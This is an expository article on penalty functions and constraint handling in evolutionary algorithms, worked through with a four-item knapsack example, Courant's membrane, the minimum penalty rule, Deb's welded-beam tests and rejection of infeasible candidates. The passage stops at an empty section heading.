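# Penalty functions and constraint handling in evolutionary algorithms

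## Why a constraint has to be built into an evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, repeatedly varying them at random and selecting the better ones until it finds a good enough solution or reaches its computing limit. People use these algorithms on problems that are hard to solve exactly, such as choosing the dimensions of a pressure vessel, scheduling university classes, or planning a robot's path through a room full of obstacles. Such problems almost always have constraints. For example, the vessel has to withstand its pressure, and no lecturer can teach in two rooms at once. The basic algorithm does not check whether candidates satisfy these constraints. Constraint-handling techniques add this check, and the oldest and most common of them is the penalty function, which lowers the score of any candidate that breaks a constraint.

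### How an evolutionary algorithm works

The idea dates from the 1940s. Eiben (2002), in *The most powerful computing in the universe?*, traces it to a proposal for "genetical or evolutionary search" that Turing made in 1948, and to computer experiments that Bremermann ran in 1962. During the 1960s Fogel and Holland in the United States, and Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany, developed three versions of it: evolutionary programming, the genetic algorithm and evolution strategies. Since the early 1990s researchers have treated them as dialects of one method. They differ mostly in how they write a candidate down. Genetic algorithms traditionally use strings of bits, evolution strategies lists of real numbers. The loop is much the same in all of them:

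1. Create a random population and compute the fitness of each candidate, that is, the score by which selection will compare it with others.
2. Select parents, with better chances for the fitter candidates.
3. Recombine the parents in pairs, so that each child takes some parts from one parent and the rest from the other. This operation is also called crossover.
4. Mutate the children by small random changes.
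5. Compute the children's fitness, let them replace some or all of the old population, and return to step 2.

Eiben works through one round by hand. The task is to find the whole number between 0 and 31 with the largest square, and each candidate is a string of five bits, so 11000 stands for 24. The random starting population contains 13, 24, 8 and 19, with fitness 169, 576, 64 and 361. Each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness. The number 24 has 49% of the total fitness and becomes a parent twice, while 8 is not selected. Crossover then cuts two parent strings at the same random point and swaps their tails. Cutting 11000 (24) and 10011 (19) after the second bit gives 11011 (27) and 10000 (16). The other pair gives 12 and 25. The average fitness rises from 293 to 439 and the best from 576 to 729. Mutation, which Eiben leaves out for simplicity, would occasionally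 flip a bit.

In this loop, only the fitness calculation involves squares. Crossover and mutation change bits, and selection compares scores. In *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, Michalewicz calls the evaluation function "the only link between the problem and the algorithm". He adds that selection in proportion to fitness needs a number for every candidate. Tournament selection, which draws a few candidates and keeps the best, and selection by rank need only a rule for deciding which candidate is better. This matters a good deal for constraints because a designer using either of these two methods does not have to say how much better one candidate is than another.

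### Why the standard operators ignore constraints

Suppose that Eiben's problem also required the number to be at most 25. All four members of the starting population meet this condition, but crossover produces the child 27, which violates it even though both its parents meet it. Selection then favors 27 because it has the highest fitness in the new population. If nothing else changes, each draw for the next set of parents will pick it with a probability of about 42%.

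In almost any constrained problem, an evolutionary search can produce solutions that violate the constraints. Eiben and Smith (2015) point out in *Constraint Handling* that parents that satisfy a constraint may have offspring that don't. An earlier tutorial, *Evolutionary Algorithms and Constraint Satisfaction*, calls mutation and recombination "blind" to constraints, which seems to make evolutionary algorithms a poor choice for constrained problems.

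Lecture slides adapted from Eiben and Smith's textbook, *Evolutionary Computing*, give the reason. A candidate is a list of variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and each variable has its own domain $D_i$ of allowed values. Standard mutation replaces $x_i$ with another member of $D_i$. Standard crossover gives the child, for each variable, the value of one parent or (where the variable is continuous) some value between the two. Every child therefore stays inside the product $D_1 \times \dots \times D_n$ and satisfies the limits on single variables, but it may violate a condition that involves several variables. In the example, each of the five bits of 11011 has an allowed value, but the limit of 25 applies to all five together.

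How much of a problem counts as a constraint depends partly on the modeller. The slides use the example of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through $n$ cities. If any list of $n$ cities can be a candidate, the problem needs a constraint that each city appears once. Allowing only permutations of the cities removes that constraint from the problem statement, but the operators must then enforce it, because standard crossover of two permutations easily produces a list with one city twice and another missing.

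For a long time, researchers on numerical problems had little reason to worry about constraints. Michalewicz observed that most of the test functions they had used in the previous twenty years, including the five that De Jong proposed in 1975, had no constraints beyond the range of each variable. People working on scheduling and timetabling had to deal with constraints much sooner. In *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, Coello Coello (2002) still complained that users commonly disregard the fact that these algorithms are procedures for unconstrained optimization.

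### The constrained problem and its notation

The literature states the problem in a standard form:

$$\text{minimize } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0,\ i = 1,\dots,m, \qquad h_j(x) = 0,\ j = 1,\dots,p.$$

Here $f$ is the objective, the quantity to minimize before adding any penalty. The $g_i$ are inequality constraints, the $h_j$ are equality constraints, and each variable has a lower and an upper bound. This form loses no generality, because maximizing a quantity is the same as minimizing its negative, and a rule such as "the weight must be at most 10" can be written as "weight minus 10 is at most 0". *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) uses this form, as does *RDEx-CSOP* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report on an entry to the 2025 competition of the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation.

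The bounds on the variables define the search space. The feasible region is the set of candidates in that space that satisfy every constraint; all other candidates are infeasible. The feasible region need not be connected. Michalewicz draws it as four separate parts, and a population may well be scattered over several of them and the infeasible space between. An inequality constraint is active at a point where it holds with equality, $g_i(x) = 0$. Equality constraints are active at every feasible point. Active constraints matter because, according to Coello Coello, many of the problems people use evolutionary algorithms to solve have their optimum on the boundary of the feasible region, where a small step in the wrong direction violates a constraint.

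Constraint violation is a number that is zero for a feasible candidate and measures how far an infeasible one breaks the constraints. For a single inequality it is $\max(0, g_i(x))$: nothing while the constraint holds, and the size of the excess once it fails. For an equality the natural measure is $|h_j(x)|$. Equalities bring a difficulty of their own with continuous variables, since the points that satisfy one exactly take up none of the volume of the search space, and random variation will practically never land on them. The usual remedy is to turn the equality into an inequality,

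$$|h_j(x)| - \varepsilon \le 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, the amount of violation that still counts as acceptable. Tao and colleagues set it at 0.0001 and take the average over all constraints as the violation of a candidate:

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{m+p}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0, g_i(x)) + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\max(0, |h_j(x)| - \varepsilon)\right].$$

The tolerance and the averaging in a formula like this are both choices that are easy to overlook. The tolerance changes the problem slightly because it admits candidates that the original equality would exclude, and searches have at times exploited this slack. Averaging combines quantities that may have nothing in common. An excess stress in pascals will outweigh an excess length in metres simply because of the units. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello normalize the constraint values before summing them, while Tao and colleagues average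 the raw values.

### A knapsack with four items

In a small example used again in later sections, a knapsack can carry a weight of 10, and there are four items to choose from.

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 2 |

A candidate is a string of four bits, one for each item, so 1010 means "take A and C". The objective is to maximize total value, subject to the single constraint $g(x) = \text{weight} - 10 \le 0$. Of the 16 possible sets, 11 are feasible. The best feasible set is AC, which is worth 90 and weighs 9. The constraint is not active at AC, because one unit of capacity is unused, but it is active at BCD, which fills the knapsack exactly and is worth only 80.

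An evolutionary algorithm with plain value as its fitness will not settle on AC. Every item has a positive value, so every change of a 0 into a 1 looks like an improvement, and the search climbs to 1111, the set ABCD. That is worth 140 and weighs 16, which is 6 over the limit. The other infeasible sets lie along the way:

| Infeasible set | Value | Weight | Excess weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 100 | 11 | 1 |
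| ACD | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| ABD | 110 | 13 | 3 |
| ABC | 130 | 14 | 4 |
| ABCD | 140 | 16 | 6 |

All five are worth more than the best feasible set, AC. Two of the four single-bit mutations of AC, adding B and adding D, break the limit and raise the value. Without the constraint built in, an algorithm that had found AC would therefore replace it with an infeasible set.

Excess weight is a convenient but rather crude measure of how wrong a candidate is. AB and ACD have the same value and the same excess weight, so no score computed from those two numbers can separate them. Yet removing D from ACD gives the optimum, whereas the best that removing an item from AB can give is A alone, worth 60. Michalewicz makes the same point about a knapsack of capacity 99. One overfull load weighs 100 and may consist of five items of weight 20. Another weighs 105 but may include a nearly worthless item of weight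 6, whose removal brings the load to exactly 99. The second load exceeds the capacity by six times as much but may be a much better starting point.

### Exterior and interior penalties

An exterior penalty adds the violation to the objective, multiplied by a weight. Coello Coello's general formula, written here for minimization, is

$$\text{fitness}(x) = f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i \max(0, g_i(x))^{\beta} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j\, |h_j(x)|^{\gamma}.$$

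The positive constants $r_i$ and $c_j$ are the penalty weights, which convert violation into lost fitness, and the exponents $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are normally 1 or 2. In a maximization problem the penalty is subtracted, so with exponent 1 the knapsack's fitness is the value minus $r$ times the excess weight. ABCD scores $140 - 6r$, AB and ACD both score $100 - r$, and AC scores 90 for any $r$. The penalty turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one that the ordinary loop can handle, but somebody has to choose $r$, and the winner depends on that choice. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) uses a penalty in its mathematical analysis and still describes penalties as the most common way to handle constraints in evolutionary algorithms.

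Coello Coello credits the method to the mathematician Richard Courant, in the 1940s. Courant was not thinking about search algorithms. In an address of 1941, printed in 1943, Courant, in *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, discussed elastic membranes, whose equilibrium shape is the one that minimizes an energy. A membrane clamped at its edge obeys a rigid constraint: the deflection $u$ is zero all along the boundary. Courant let the edge move freely and added an energy term instead, $\gamma \int u^2\, ds$, the squared deflection summed along the boundary and multiplied by a constant $\gamma$ (unrelated to the exponent above). Minimizing the total then gives the boundary condition

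$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial n} - \gamma u = 0,$$

where $\partial u / \partial n$ is the slope of the membrane at its edge, measured inward. Dividing by $\gamma$ shows what happens as the constant grows: $u$ equals the slope divided by $\gamma$, and shrinks towards zero. The clamped edge is the limit of an ever stiffer spring. Courant thought this the right way to see rigid constraints in general, as idealizations of very large restoring forces. The ingredients of the exterior penalty are all present, a squared violation and a weight on it. So is its weakness, because at any finite $\gamma$ an edge under tension still gives a little.

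An interior penalty, or barrier, increasingly penalizes feasible candidates as they approach the boundary of the feasible region. For a minimization problem with inequality constraints $g_i(x) \le 0$, a common version adds the term $-\mu \sum_i \log(-g_i(x))$ to the objective, where $\mu$ is a positive constant. Near the boundary, $-g_i(x)$ approaches zero and its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the penalized objective grows without bound. The logarithm is defined only for positive arguments, so the solution has to lie strictly inside the feasible region, as Stephen Wright explains for the case where the constraints are lower bounds on the variables. Under suitable conditions, these solutions approach a solution of the original problem as $\mu$ shrinks towards zero. Shanno (2012) traces the approach to an unpublished 1955 manuscript by Frisch, and its full development to Fiacco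 and McCormick in 1968.

Margaret Wright recounts in *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (2005) that practitioners used barrier methods widely in the 1960s and nearly forgot them in the 1970s, and that interior methods have since become pervasive. Researchers in evolutionary computing, however, passed barriers over because a barrier method has to start from a feasible point, while an exterior penalty does not. Coello Coello notes that in many of the intended applications, finding any feasible solution is itself NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello accordingly assume that the first generation may contain only infeasible candidates.

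Finding a feasible starting point seems to be only part of the problem. It is easy in the knapsack example, since an empty knapsack breaks no limit. But a barrier works only if the search approaches the boundary in steps small enough for the rising penalty to influence it, and mutation and crossover can jump past the boundary. Adding B to AC raises the weight from 9 to 14 in one move, and the barrier then requires the logarithm of $-4$, which is undefined. The algorithm would have no score for the child and would have to discard it. BCD is feasible, but it would get an infinite penalty because it fills the knapsack exactly.

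### Where a constraint can enter

Penalties are not the only option, and the choice has widened over time. In 1989, as Michalewicz reports, Richardson and colleagues could still sort all attempts with genetic algorithms into two groups: those that modified the operators and those that penalized violations. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello distinguish four classes of early methods, and a recent survey of the field in *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) adds several newer families. Going by the place in the loop where the constraint takes effect, there are four possibilities:

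- The score. A penalty lowers the fitness of infeasible candidates, and selection proceeds as before. This is simple and works for any problem with a measure of violation, but it packs everything into a single number, and AB and ACD show how much that number can lose.
- The comparison. Objective and violation remain two separate numbers, and a rule decides which of two candidates wins, for instance that a feasible one always beats an infeasible one. Tournament and ranking selection need nothing more.
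- The representation. The encoding or the operators ensure that every candidate yields a feasible solution. If the algorithm reads a bit string from left to right as "take this item if it still fits", even 1111 packs only A and C.
- A separate objective. The search treats low violation as a second goal beside high value, and keeps a range of compromises between the two in its population.

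## Fixed penalty weights and the minimum penalty rule

With a fixed, or static, penalty, the user chooses the weights before the run and keeps them constant throughout. The table gives scores for the knapsack's five overweight sets at four values of $r$, the penalty per unit of excess weight, with two feasible sets for comparison.

| Set | Score | r = 3 | r = 7 | r = 11 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
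| ABCD | 140 − 6r | 122 | 98 | 74 | −160 |
| ABC | 130 − 4r | 118 | 102 | 86 | −70 |
| ABD | 110 − 3r | 101 | 89 | 77 | −40 |
| AB, ACD | 100 − r | 97 | 93 | 89 | 50 |
| AC | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| BCD | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

ABCD has the highest score when $r$ is below 5, and ABC when $r$ is between 5 and 10. AC, the right answer, has the highest score only when $r$ is above 10. At exactly 10, ABC, AB, ACD and AC all score 90. So with $r = 7$, even a perfect search returns ABC, which weighs 14. Michalewicz's *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* reports the same problem in experiments. With moderate weights, the algorithm may converge to an infeasible solution because that solution still scores better than the feasible ones, even with its penalty.

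### Linear and squared penalties

Squaring the excess leaves the knapsack's threshold at 10, because AB and ACD exceed the limit by exactly one unit and squaring 1 gives 1. It does change the ranking below the threshold. Larger violations incur heavy penalties at lower values of $r$, so AB and ACD tie for first place from $r = 2$ to $r = 10$.

No load in this knapsack exceeds the limit by less than 1. With continuous variables there is no smallest violation, and a squared penalty then leaves a little of it in place at every finite weight. Take the problem of minimizing $x$ subject to $x \ge 1$, whose answer is plainly 1. For $x < 1$ the penalized objective is

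$$x + r(1-x)^2,$$

with derivative $1 - 2r(1-x)$. This is zero at

$$x = 1 - \frac{1}{2r}.$$

At $r = 10$ the minimum lies at 0.95, and the weight has to reach 5,000 before the violation shrinks to 0.0001, the tolerance that Tao and colleagues allow for equality constraints. Near the boundary, the square of a small violation is far smaller than the violation itself, while the objective keeps improving at the same rate, so a tiny violation always improves the penalized objective. Courant's membrane likewise yields slightly at any finite stiffness.

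With a linear penalty, the objective becomes $x + r(1-x)$, which has a constant slope of $1 - r$ below the boundary. If $r$ exceeds 1, the minimum is at exactly $x = 1$; if $r$ is less than 1, it is at the lower bound of $x$. Optimizers call a penalty exact if it has such a finite threshold. *An exact penalty function* (Conn and Gould, 1987) defines exactness this way, although its parameter multiplies the objective and so has to be *small* enough. The derivative of the linear form jumps at the boundary, which causes trouble for methods that follow gradients but should matter much less to an evolutionary algorithm, which uses none. Even so, the squared form is common in evolutionary work. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) and *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) both use it.

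### When a weight changes the ranking

Tournament and rank selection only use the order of the candidates, so a change of weight has no effect on them until two candidates swap places. Runarsson and Yao built their analysis on this. Suppose the population stands in order of penalized fitness, for minimization, and let $\varphi_i$ be the violation term of the candidate in place $i$. For two neighbours in the order,

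$$f_i + r\varphi_i \le f_{i+1} + r\varphi_{i+1}.$$

The critical penalty coefficient of the pair is the weight at which the two would tie:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{f_{i+1} - f_i}{\varphi_i - \varphi_{i+1}}, \qquad \varphi_i \ne \varphi_{i+1}.$$

If the candidate in front has the better objective but the larger violation, it ranks ahead because of its objective, and raising $r$ above $\tilde r_i$ would reverse the order. If it has the smaller violation but the worse objective, it ranks ahead because of the penalty, and the order would reverse if $r$ fell below $\tilde r_i$. If it is better on both counts, $\tilde r_i$ is negative and the candidate stays ahead for any positive $r$.

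Suppose that a knapsack population consists of ABCD, ABC, ABD and AC. The critical coefficient for two candidates is their difference in value divided by their difference in excess weight. It is $10/2 = 5$ for ABCD and ABC, $20/1 = 20$ for ABC and ABD, and $20/3 \approx 6.7$ for ABD and AC. When the penalty coefficient $r$ is below 5, the four candidates rank by value, as if there were no weight limit, which Runarsson and Yao call underpenalization. When $r$ is above 20, they rank by excess weight, and value only breaks ties. This is overpenalization. Between 5 and 20, both quantities affect the order. At $r = 15$, AC ranks first with a penalized value of 90, but ABC (70) still ranks ahead of the lighter ABD (65).

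In general, the lower bound is the smallest critical coefficient among neighbours when the population is sorted by objective alone, and the upper bound is the largest one among neighbours when it is sorted by violation alone. Both bounds are properties of the current population, not of the problem. If ABD dies out, the remaining neighbours have critical coefficients of 5 and 10, so an unchanged weight of 15, which had been a compromise, now overpenalizes. This seems the most useful point in the analysis because it explains why the same constant can work at one stage of a run and fail at another. Runarsson and Yao conclude that finding a good $r$ is itself a difficult optimization problem, and they go on to use stochastic ranking, which ranks candidates without one.

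### The minimum penalty rule

The best-known advice on choosing a weight is the minimum penalty rule. In Coello Coello's wording, the penalty should be as low as possible, just above the limit below which infeasible solutions are optimal. For a minimization problem with best feasible solution $x^*$ and a penalty of $r$ times the violation $v(x)$, that limit is

$$r_{\min} = \max_{x \text{ infeasible}} \frac{f(x^*) - f(x)}{v(x)},$$

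the best rate at which any infeasible candidate turns violation into an improvement on $x^*$. In the knapsack AB, ACD and ABC all reach the maximum, which is 10. The rule would recommend a weight of perhaps 11.

The table shows the problem with a lower penalty. Coello Coello adds that a low penalty is negligible beside the objective, so the search spends much of its time among infeasible candidates. A much higher penalty drives the population quickly into the interior of the feasible region, and if the optimum lies on the boundary, the population has trouble getting back to it. With such a penalty, if the feasible region consists of separate parts, the population also tends to settle in one and cannot reach another unless the two are very close together.

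The knapsack has a small version of this problem. A search that has found BCD, worth 80, and flips one bit at a time needs three flips to reach AC (A in, B out, D out). At $r = 11$ the easiest route goes through ABCD (74) and ACD (89), so the search has to accept a temporary loss of only 6. At $r = 50$ those two sets score −160 and 50, so the easiest route goes through CD (40) instead, and the temporary loss is 40. AC is the best set at both weights, but it is much harder to reach at $r = 50$.

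The rule is hard to apply because the formula for $r_{\min}$ contains $f(x^*)$, the value of the solution that the search is supposed to find. Coello Coello attributes the difficulty to the boundary, whose location is often unknown. In many applications the constraints have no algebraic form, and a simulator determines whether each candidate fails. The threshold also depends on units. Stating the knapsack's values in cents instead of dollars would raise it from 10 to 1,000, so a weight that worked on one problem is little help in choosing one for the next.

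The rule also protects only the best solution. At $r = 11$, AB scores 89, and every single flip makes it worse: removing B gives 60, removing A gives 40, adding C gives 86 and adding D gives 77. A search that flips one bit at a time and never accepts a lower score would stop at this overweight load, even though the penalty weight obeys the rule. AB remains a local optimum until $r$ passes 40, when removing B raises the score. A search that can flip two bits at once can escape by exchanging B for C to reach AC. Deb warns that penalties can create such artificial local optima and expects them mainly at large penalty weights, from interactions among several constraints, but the knapsack has one at a low penalty weight with a single constraint.

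It is unclear who first stated the minimum penalty rule, and Coello Coello cites three earlier works for it. Researchers in the early years of the field were familiar with the wider problem of balancing the reward for a good objective against the penalty for a violation. Siedlecki and Sklansky (1993) wrote a handbook chapter on it, *Constrained Genetic Optimization via Dynamic Reward-penalty Balancing*. A 1989 set of guidelines about what a penalty should measure also included advice very close to the rule.

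### What to charge for

A penalty can depend on whether a candidate is infeasible, how much it violates the constraints, or how much effort it would take to make it feasible. Richardson, Palmer and colleagues (1989) compared such choices in *Some Guidelines for Genetic Algorithms with Penalty Functions*. According to Coello Coello's summary, they found that penalties based on the distance from feasibility perform better than penalties that only count violated constraints. In a problem with few constraints and few feasible solutions, penalties that only count violations are unlikely to produce any solution.

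The knapsack is an extreme case because it has one constraint, so the number of violated constraints can only be 0 or 1. Suppose every overweight set receives a fixed penalty of 60. AC is then the best set, since ABCD drops to 80. But if every set in the population is overweight, they all receive the same penalty and are still ranked by value, so selection pushes towards ABCD, the heaviest set. The fixed penalty doesn't guide the search towards feasible sets until one appears by chance.

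Counting satisfied constraints can still work in a favourable setting. Coello Coello describes a method by Kuri Morales in which an infeasible candidate's score depends only on the share of constraints it satisfies, multiplied by a constant of one billion. The method solved several difficult nonlinear problems, apparently because of the self-adaptive algorithm it was used with. On one function, however, the first generation contained no feasible candidates, their scores were nearly equal, and a separate run had to supply the starting population. Richardson and colleagues had predicted more or less this failure.

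Their other guidelines concern the *completion cost*, the cost of turning an infeasible candidate into a feasible one. A penalty should be close to the expected completion cost and should not often fall below it. If it often does, the search may find no solution. One way to measure the cost in the knapsack is the value lost by removing items until the rest fits:

| Set | Value | Cheapest removal | Completion cost | Charge at r = 11 |
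|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 100 | D | 10 | 11 |
| AB | 100 | B | 40 | 11 |
| ABD | 110 | B | 40 | 33 |
| ABC | 130 | B | 40 | 44 |
| ABCD | 140 | B and D | 50 | 66 |

A penalty slightly above the completion cost would keep AC in first place and would also separate AB from ACD, which no penalty on excess weight can do. The last column shows why AB is a dead end. A penalty of 11 per unit is about right for ACD but far too low for AB, because the only removal that makes AB feasible has a high cost. In this respect, the guideline applies the minimum penalty rule to each candidate separately, which is better advice than using a single lowest weight but takes more work. Coello Coello notes that the expected completion cost sometimes has to be estimated, for instance by rescaling the distances for several constraints. It is also unclear how to combine the expected completion cost with the maximum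 completion cost, which Richardson and colleagues recommend using as well.

Some penalty functions combine a fixed penalty for being infeasible with one that depends on the size of the violation. In *Optimization of Composite Structures by Genetic Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Raphael Haftka, Le Riche (1994) looked for the thinnest composite plate that would carry its loads without failing. The most efficient strategy used this combination, with the second penalty proportional to the violation. Together with better selection and mutation operators, it reduced the average computation needed for the search by more than half, but the thesis's summary gives no separate figure for the penalty.

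The one-variable example suggests why a fixed part may help. The lowest score with the squared penalty is $1 - 1/(4r)$, only $1/(4r)$ below the feasible score of 1. Adding any fixed charge larger than this gap to infeasible points makes $x = 1$ the best point. At $r = 10$, a charge of 0.03 is enough. The variable part still guides infeasible candidates toward the feasible region.

In 1994 Homaifar, Lai and Qi published a more elaborate static scheme, which Michalewicz describes step by step. For each constraint, the user divides the possible violations into $\ell$ levels and gives each level its own coefficient, with larger coefficients for worse levels. The penalty for violating constraint $j$ at level $i$ is the coefficient $R_{ij}$ times the squared violation. The user can therefore treat each constraint separately and penalize small violations lightly without tolerating large ones.

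With $m$ constraints and $\ell$ levels, the user has to set $m(2\ell+1)$ parameters, or 45 for five constraints and four levels, and know beforehand how large the violations are likely to be. Michalewicz found that the quality of the solutions depended heavily on these parameters, and that very large coefficients amounted to rejecting every infeasible candidate.

Penalties with levels gave uneven results. Deb cites a test problem with five variables on which the scheme's best solution was about 2.15% worse than the best known. On another problem, with ten variables and eight constraints, a penalty with levels was the best of the techniques Michalewicz compared. Its best run came within 2% of the optimum of 24.306, but the median of its ten runs was 29.258, about 20% above the optimum.

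Omitting the weight from the formula is still a choice, because it sets the weight to 1 in whatever units the problem uses. Hoffmeister and Sprave, also covered in Coello Coello's survey, do this by using the square root of the summed squared violations as the penalty. In the knapsack example, a weight of 1 makes ABCD the winner.

### A test on the welded beam

Deb measured how the penalty weight affects a whole search. His test problem, a standard one in engineering design, is to find the cheapest design for a beam welded to a support. A design has four variables: the thickness and length of the weld, and the depth and thickness of the beam. Five constraints limit the shear stress in the weld, the bending stress in the beam and the deflection at its end, set a minimum buckling load, and require the beam to be at least as thick as the weld. The cheapest known design that meets these constraints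 costs 2.38.

He ran a genetic algorithm with 10 bits per variable, a population of 80 and tournament selection for 500 generations, or 40,080 evaluations per run. He put the five constraints on a common scale by dividing each by its limit, so that a single weight $R$ on the squared violations could serve for all of them. For each value of $R$ he made 50 runs from different starting populations.

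With $R = 1$, 13 of the 50 runs found no feasible design, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. This is underpenalization. Under this scaling, a stress 10% over its limit counts as a violation of 0.1, which is squared to give a penalty of 0.01. That adds less than half a percent to the cost of a design that costs 2.38.

With large values of $R$, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but in most runs the best design was more than 50% too expensive. Deb's explanation is that the first feasible design to appear has a huge advantage over the infeasible ones, so its copies take over the population. Unless different feasible designs turn up soon, the search converges around that first design.

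The experiment shows that both extremes fail, but the weight is probably not the only cause. Later in the same paper, Deb ran a genetic algorithm on the beam problem with the same 10-bit coding but no penalty weight, using rules that prefer any feasible design to any infeasible one. No run came within 50% of the best known cost. When he added a mechanism to keep the population diverse, the best design cost 3.82 and the median 8.90. When he kept the rules and the diversity mechanism but replaced the bit strings with real numbers and operators suited to them, 28 of 50 runs came within 1% of the best known cost in the same number of evaluations. Much of the trouble at large $R$ may therefore come from the coding, which made it hard to produce new feasible designs from old ones.

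Bit strings can still produce a good result. An earlier study by Deb used them with a population of 100 and reached a cost of 2.43, but it also found that the outcome depended largely on the chosen penalty values. The three runs at $R = 1$ that came within 10% also did better than any run with the same coding under the strict rules. That weight was too low for most runs, but it allowed a few to find designs that a strict preference for feasibility missed.

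## Rejecting infeasible candidates or keeping them as stepping stones

Raising the penalty weight without limit amounts to discarding every infeasible candidate, which requires no weight. This is called the death penalty, and it is popular in evolution strategies. Some programs give infeasible candidates a fitness of zero so that they are not selected. Others, as Coello Coello describes, generate new candidates until they find a feasible one.

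Rejecting infeasible candidates requires no parameter tuning. Michalewicz, Dasgupta and colleagues add in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Constrained Engineering Problems* that the algorithm never has to evaluate an infeasible candidate or compare it with a feasible one. This helps when the infeasible design could not exist. For example, a pipe whose inner diameter exceeds its outer diameter has no meaningful weight or strength, so any value a program computes for them is arbitrary. Rejection also saves time if the constraints are quick to check and the objective needs a long simulation.

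Michalewicz expects rejection to work reasonably well when the feasible region is convex and takes up a fair part of the search space. Rejection runs into problems when either condition fails. In a convex region, the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the region, so averaging two feasible parents always produces a feasible child.

### When the first generation has no feasible member

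Suppose that 0.7% of the search space is feasible and the algorithm draws 50 candidates at random. The chance that all of them are infeasible is $0.993^{50} \approx 0.70$. When that happens, every member of the first generation has a fitness of zero, so selection cannot favor any of them. A penalty that depends on the size of the violation would at least let selection favor candidates closer to feasibility.

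Drawing new candidates until 50 are feasible takes about 7,100 draws on average. This is quick if the constraint is a formula, but it takes about 7,100 hours of simulation if each check means running a simulator for an hour. With an equality constraint on continuous variables, the sampling would never finish.

One remedy is to look for feasible candidates first and reject infeasible ones afterwards. Schoenauer and Xanthakis proposed such a method, called "behavioral memory", in 1993. The population first evolves to satisfy one constraint, ignoring the objective, until a set percentage of candidates satisfy it. The population then evolves to satisfy the next constraint, while the algorithm discards any candidate that violates an earlier one. The algorithm starts optimizing the objective only after the last constraint, and applies the death penalty from then on. The early phases need a mechanism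 for keeping the population diverse, because a population clustered in one spot is a poor sample of the feasible region.

Michalewicz and colleagues report a test of the two-phase method on two standard trusses, with 10 and 25 bars, where the task is to find the lightest structure that stays within its stress limits. When the bars were limited to 36 cross-sections, all ten runs on each truss found the exact optimum, and the populations became 80% feasible in fewer than 50 generations. With continuous cross-sections, the results were less accurate, and a gradient method needed about a hundredth of the computation. An ordinary penalty also succeeded after a little tuning, so the test shows that the two-phase method works on these trusses but gives little evidence that it is better than a penalty. In Michalewicz's own experiments, the results depended on the order of the constraints, and he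 thought the method would probably fail when the feasible region is very small.

### Infeasible stepping stones

Rejection can perform worse than other methods even when the starting population is feasible. Michalewicz tested the death penalty with a feasible starting population on five numerical problems in which at most 0.5% of the search space was feasible, and it did worse than the other methods he had surveyed. Similarly, Coello Coello reports that Coit and Smith found an adjustable penalty better than rejection in a reliability design problem, both in the quality of the final solutions and in how the search converged.

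In the knapsack example with $r = 11$, a search can get from BCD (80) to AC (90) through overweight sets with a temporary loss of only 6, as the previous section showed. If it may visit only feasible sets, it has to go through either A alone or C alone, and every such route falls to 30 or lower. The best one removes D and B and then adds A, passing through BC (70) and C (30), for a temporary loss of 50. The loss through overweight sets grows with $r$, and once $r$ passes 70, no route through them is better than the best feasible one, so the penalty has the same effect on this move as a death penalty.

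How much does this matter over a whole search? Suppose that the search starts with an empty knapsack, picks at random among the single changes that improve the score, and stops when there are none. The probabilities of each result can be worked out exactly:

| Treatment of overweight sets | AC (90, the optimum) | BCD (80) | AD (70) | AB (overweight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, r = 11 | 37.5% | 25% | 0% | 37.5% |
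| Penalty, r = 50 | 29.2% | 41.7% | 29.2% | 0% |
| Rejection | 20.8% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 0% |

Rejection finds the optimum least often. The lowest penalty finds it most often but gets stuck just as often at AB, the infeasible dead end from the previous section. At $r = 50$ the search never ends at an overweight set, and it finds the optimum more often than rejection does because it can pass through AB or ACD. This is a tiny problem and a crude search, and a population with crossover would behave differently. But the example shows that a penalty can be high enough to rule out infeasible final answers while still letting the search use infeasible sets as stepping stones.

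The same obstacle appears in larger problems wherever infeasible points separate feasible regions. A search that rejects every infeasible candidate has to cross the gap in a single jump, and long jumps rarely land in the right place. Michalewicz makes this point about non-convex regions in particular. Rejecting only some infeasible candidates can also hurt the search. In one case he describes, a method that kept every candidate within the linear constraints did worse than methods that searched the whole space and penalized violations.

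An optimum on the boundary causes a different problem, which can arise even when the feasible region is connected. For example, a search in the plane may reach a point on a straight boundary where the directions that are both feasible and improving form a wedge of 36 degrees. If mutations are equally likely in all directions, one in ten succeeds, whatever its length. Many evolution strategies adjust the length of their mutations, and Rechenberg's rule shortens them whenever fewer than one in five succeeds. It would therefore shorten them here, although longer steps are just as likely to succeed and make more progress. The search may therefore become very slow well before it reaches the optimum. In 2011, Arnold analysed a strategy that discards infeasible offspring at a single linear constraint. Spettel and Beyer count this study among the forerunners of their own work on a cone-shaped constraint.

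The case for keeping infeasible candidates goes back at least to 1989, when Richardson and colleagues objected to the belief that penalties should be harsh. They argued that a genetic algorithm works by combining partial information from the whole population, so infeasible solutions "should provide information and not just be thrown away". For the same reason, Michalewicz doubted that an infeasible candidate right next to the optimum should always rank below a feasible one far from it. The feasibility rules described in a later section require this ranking.

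### Two penalty levels in one population

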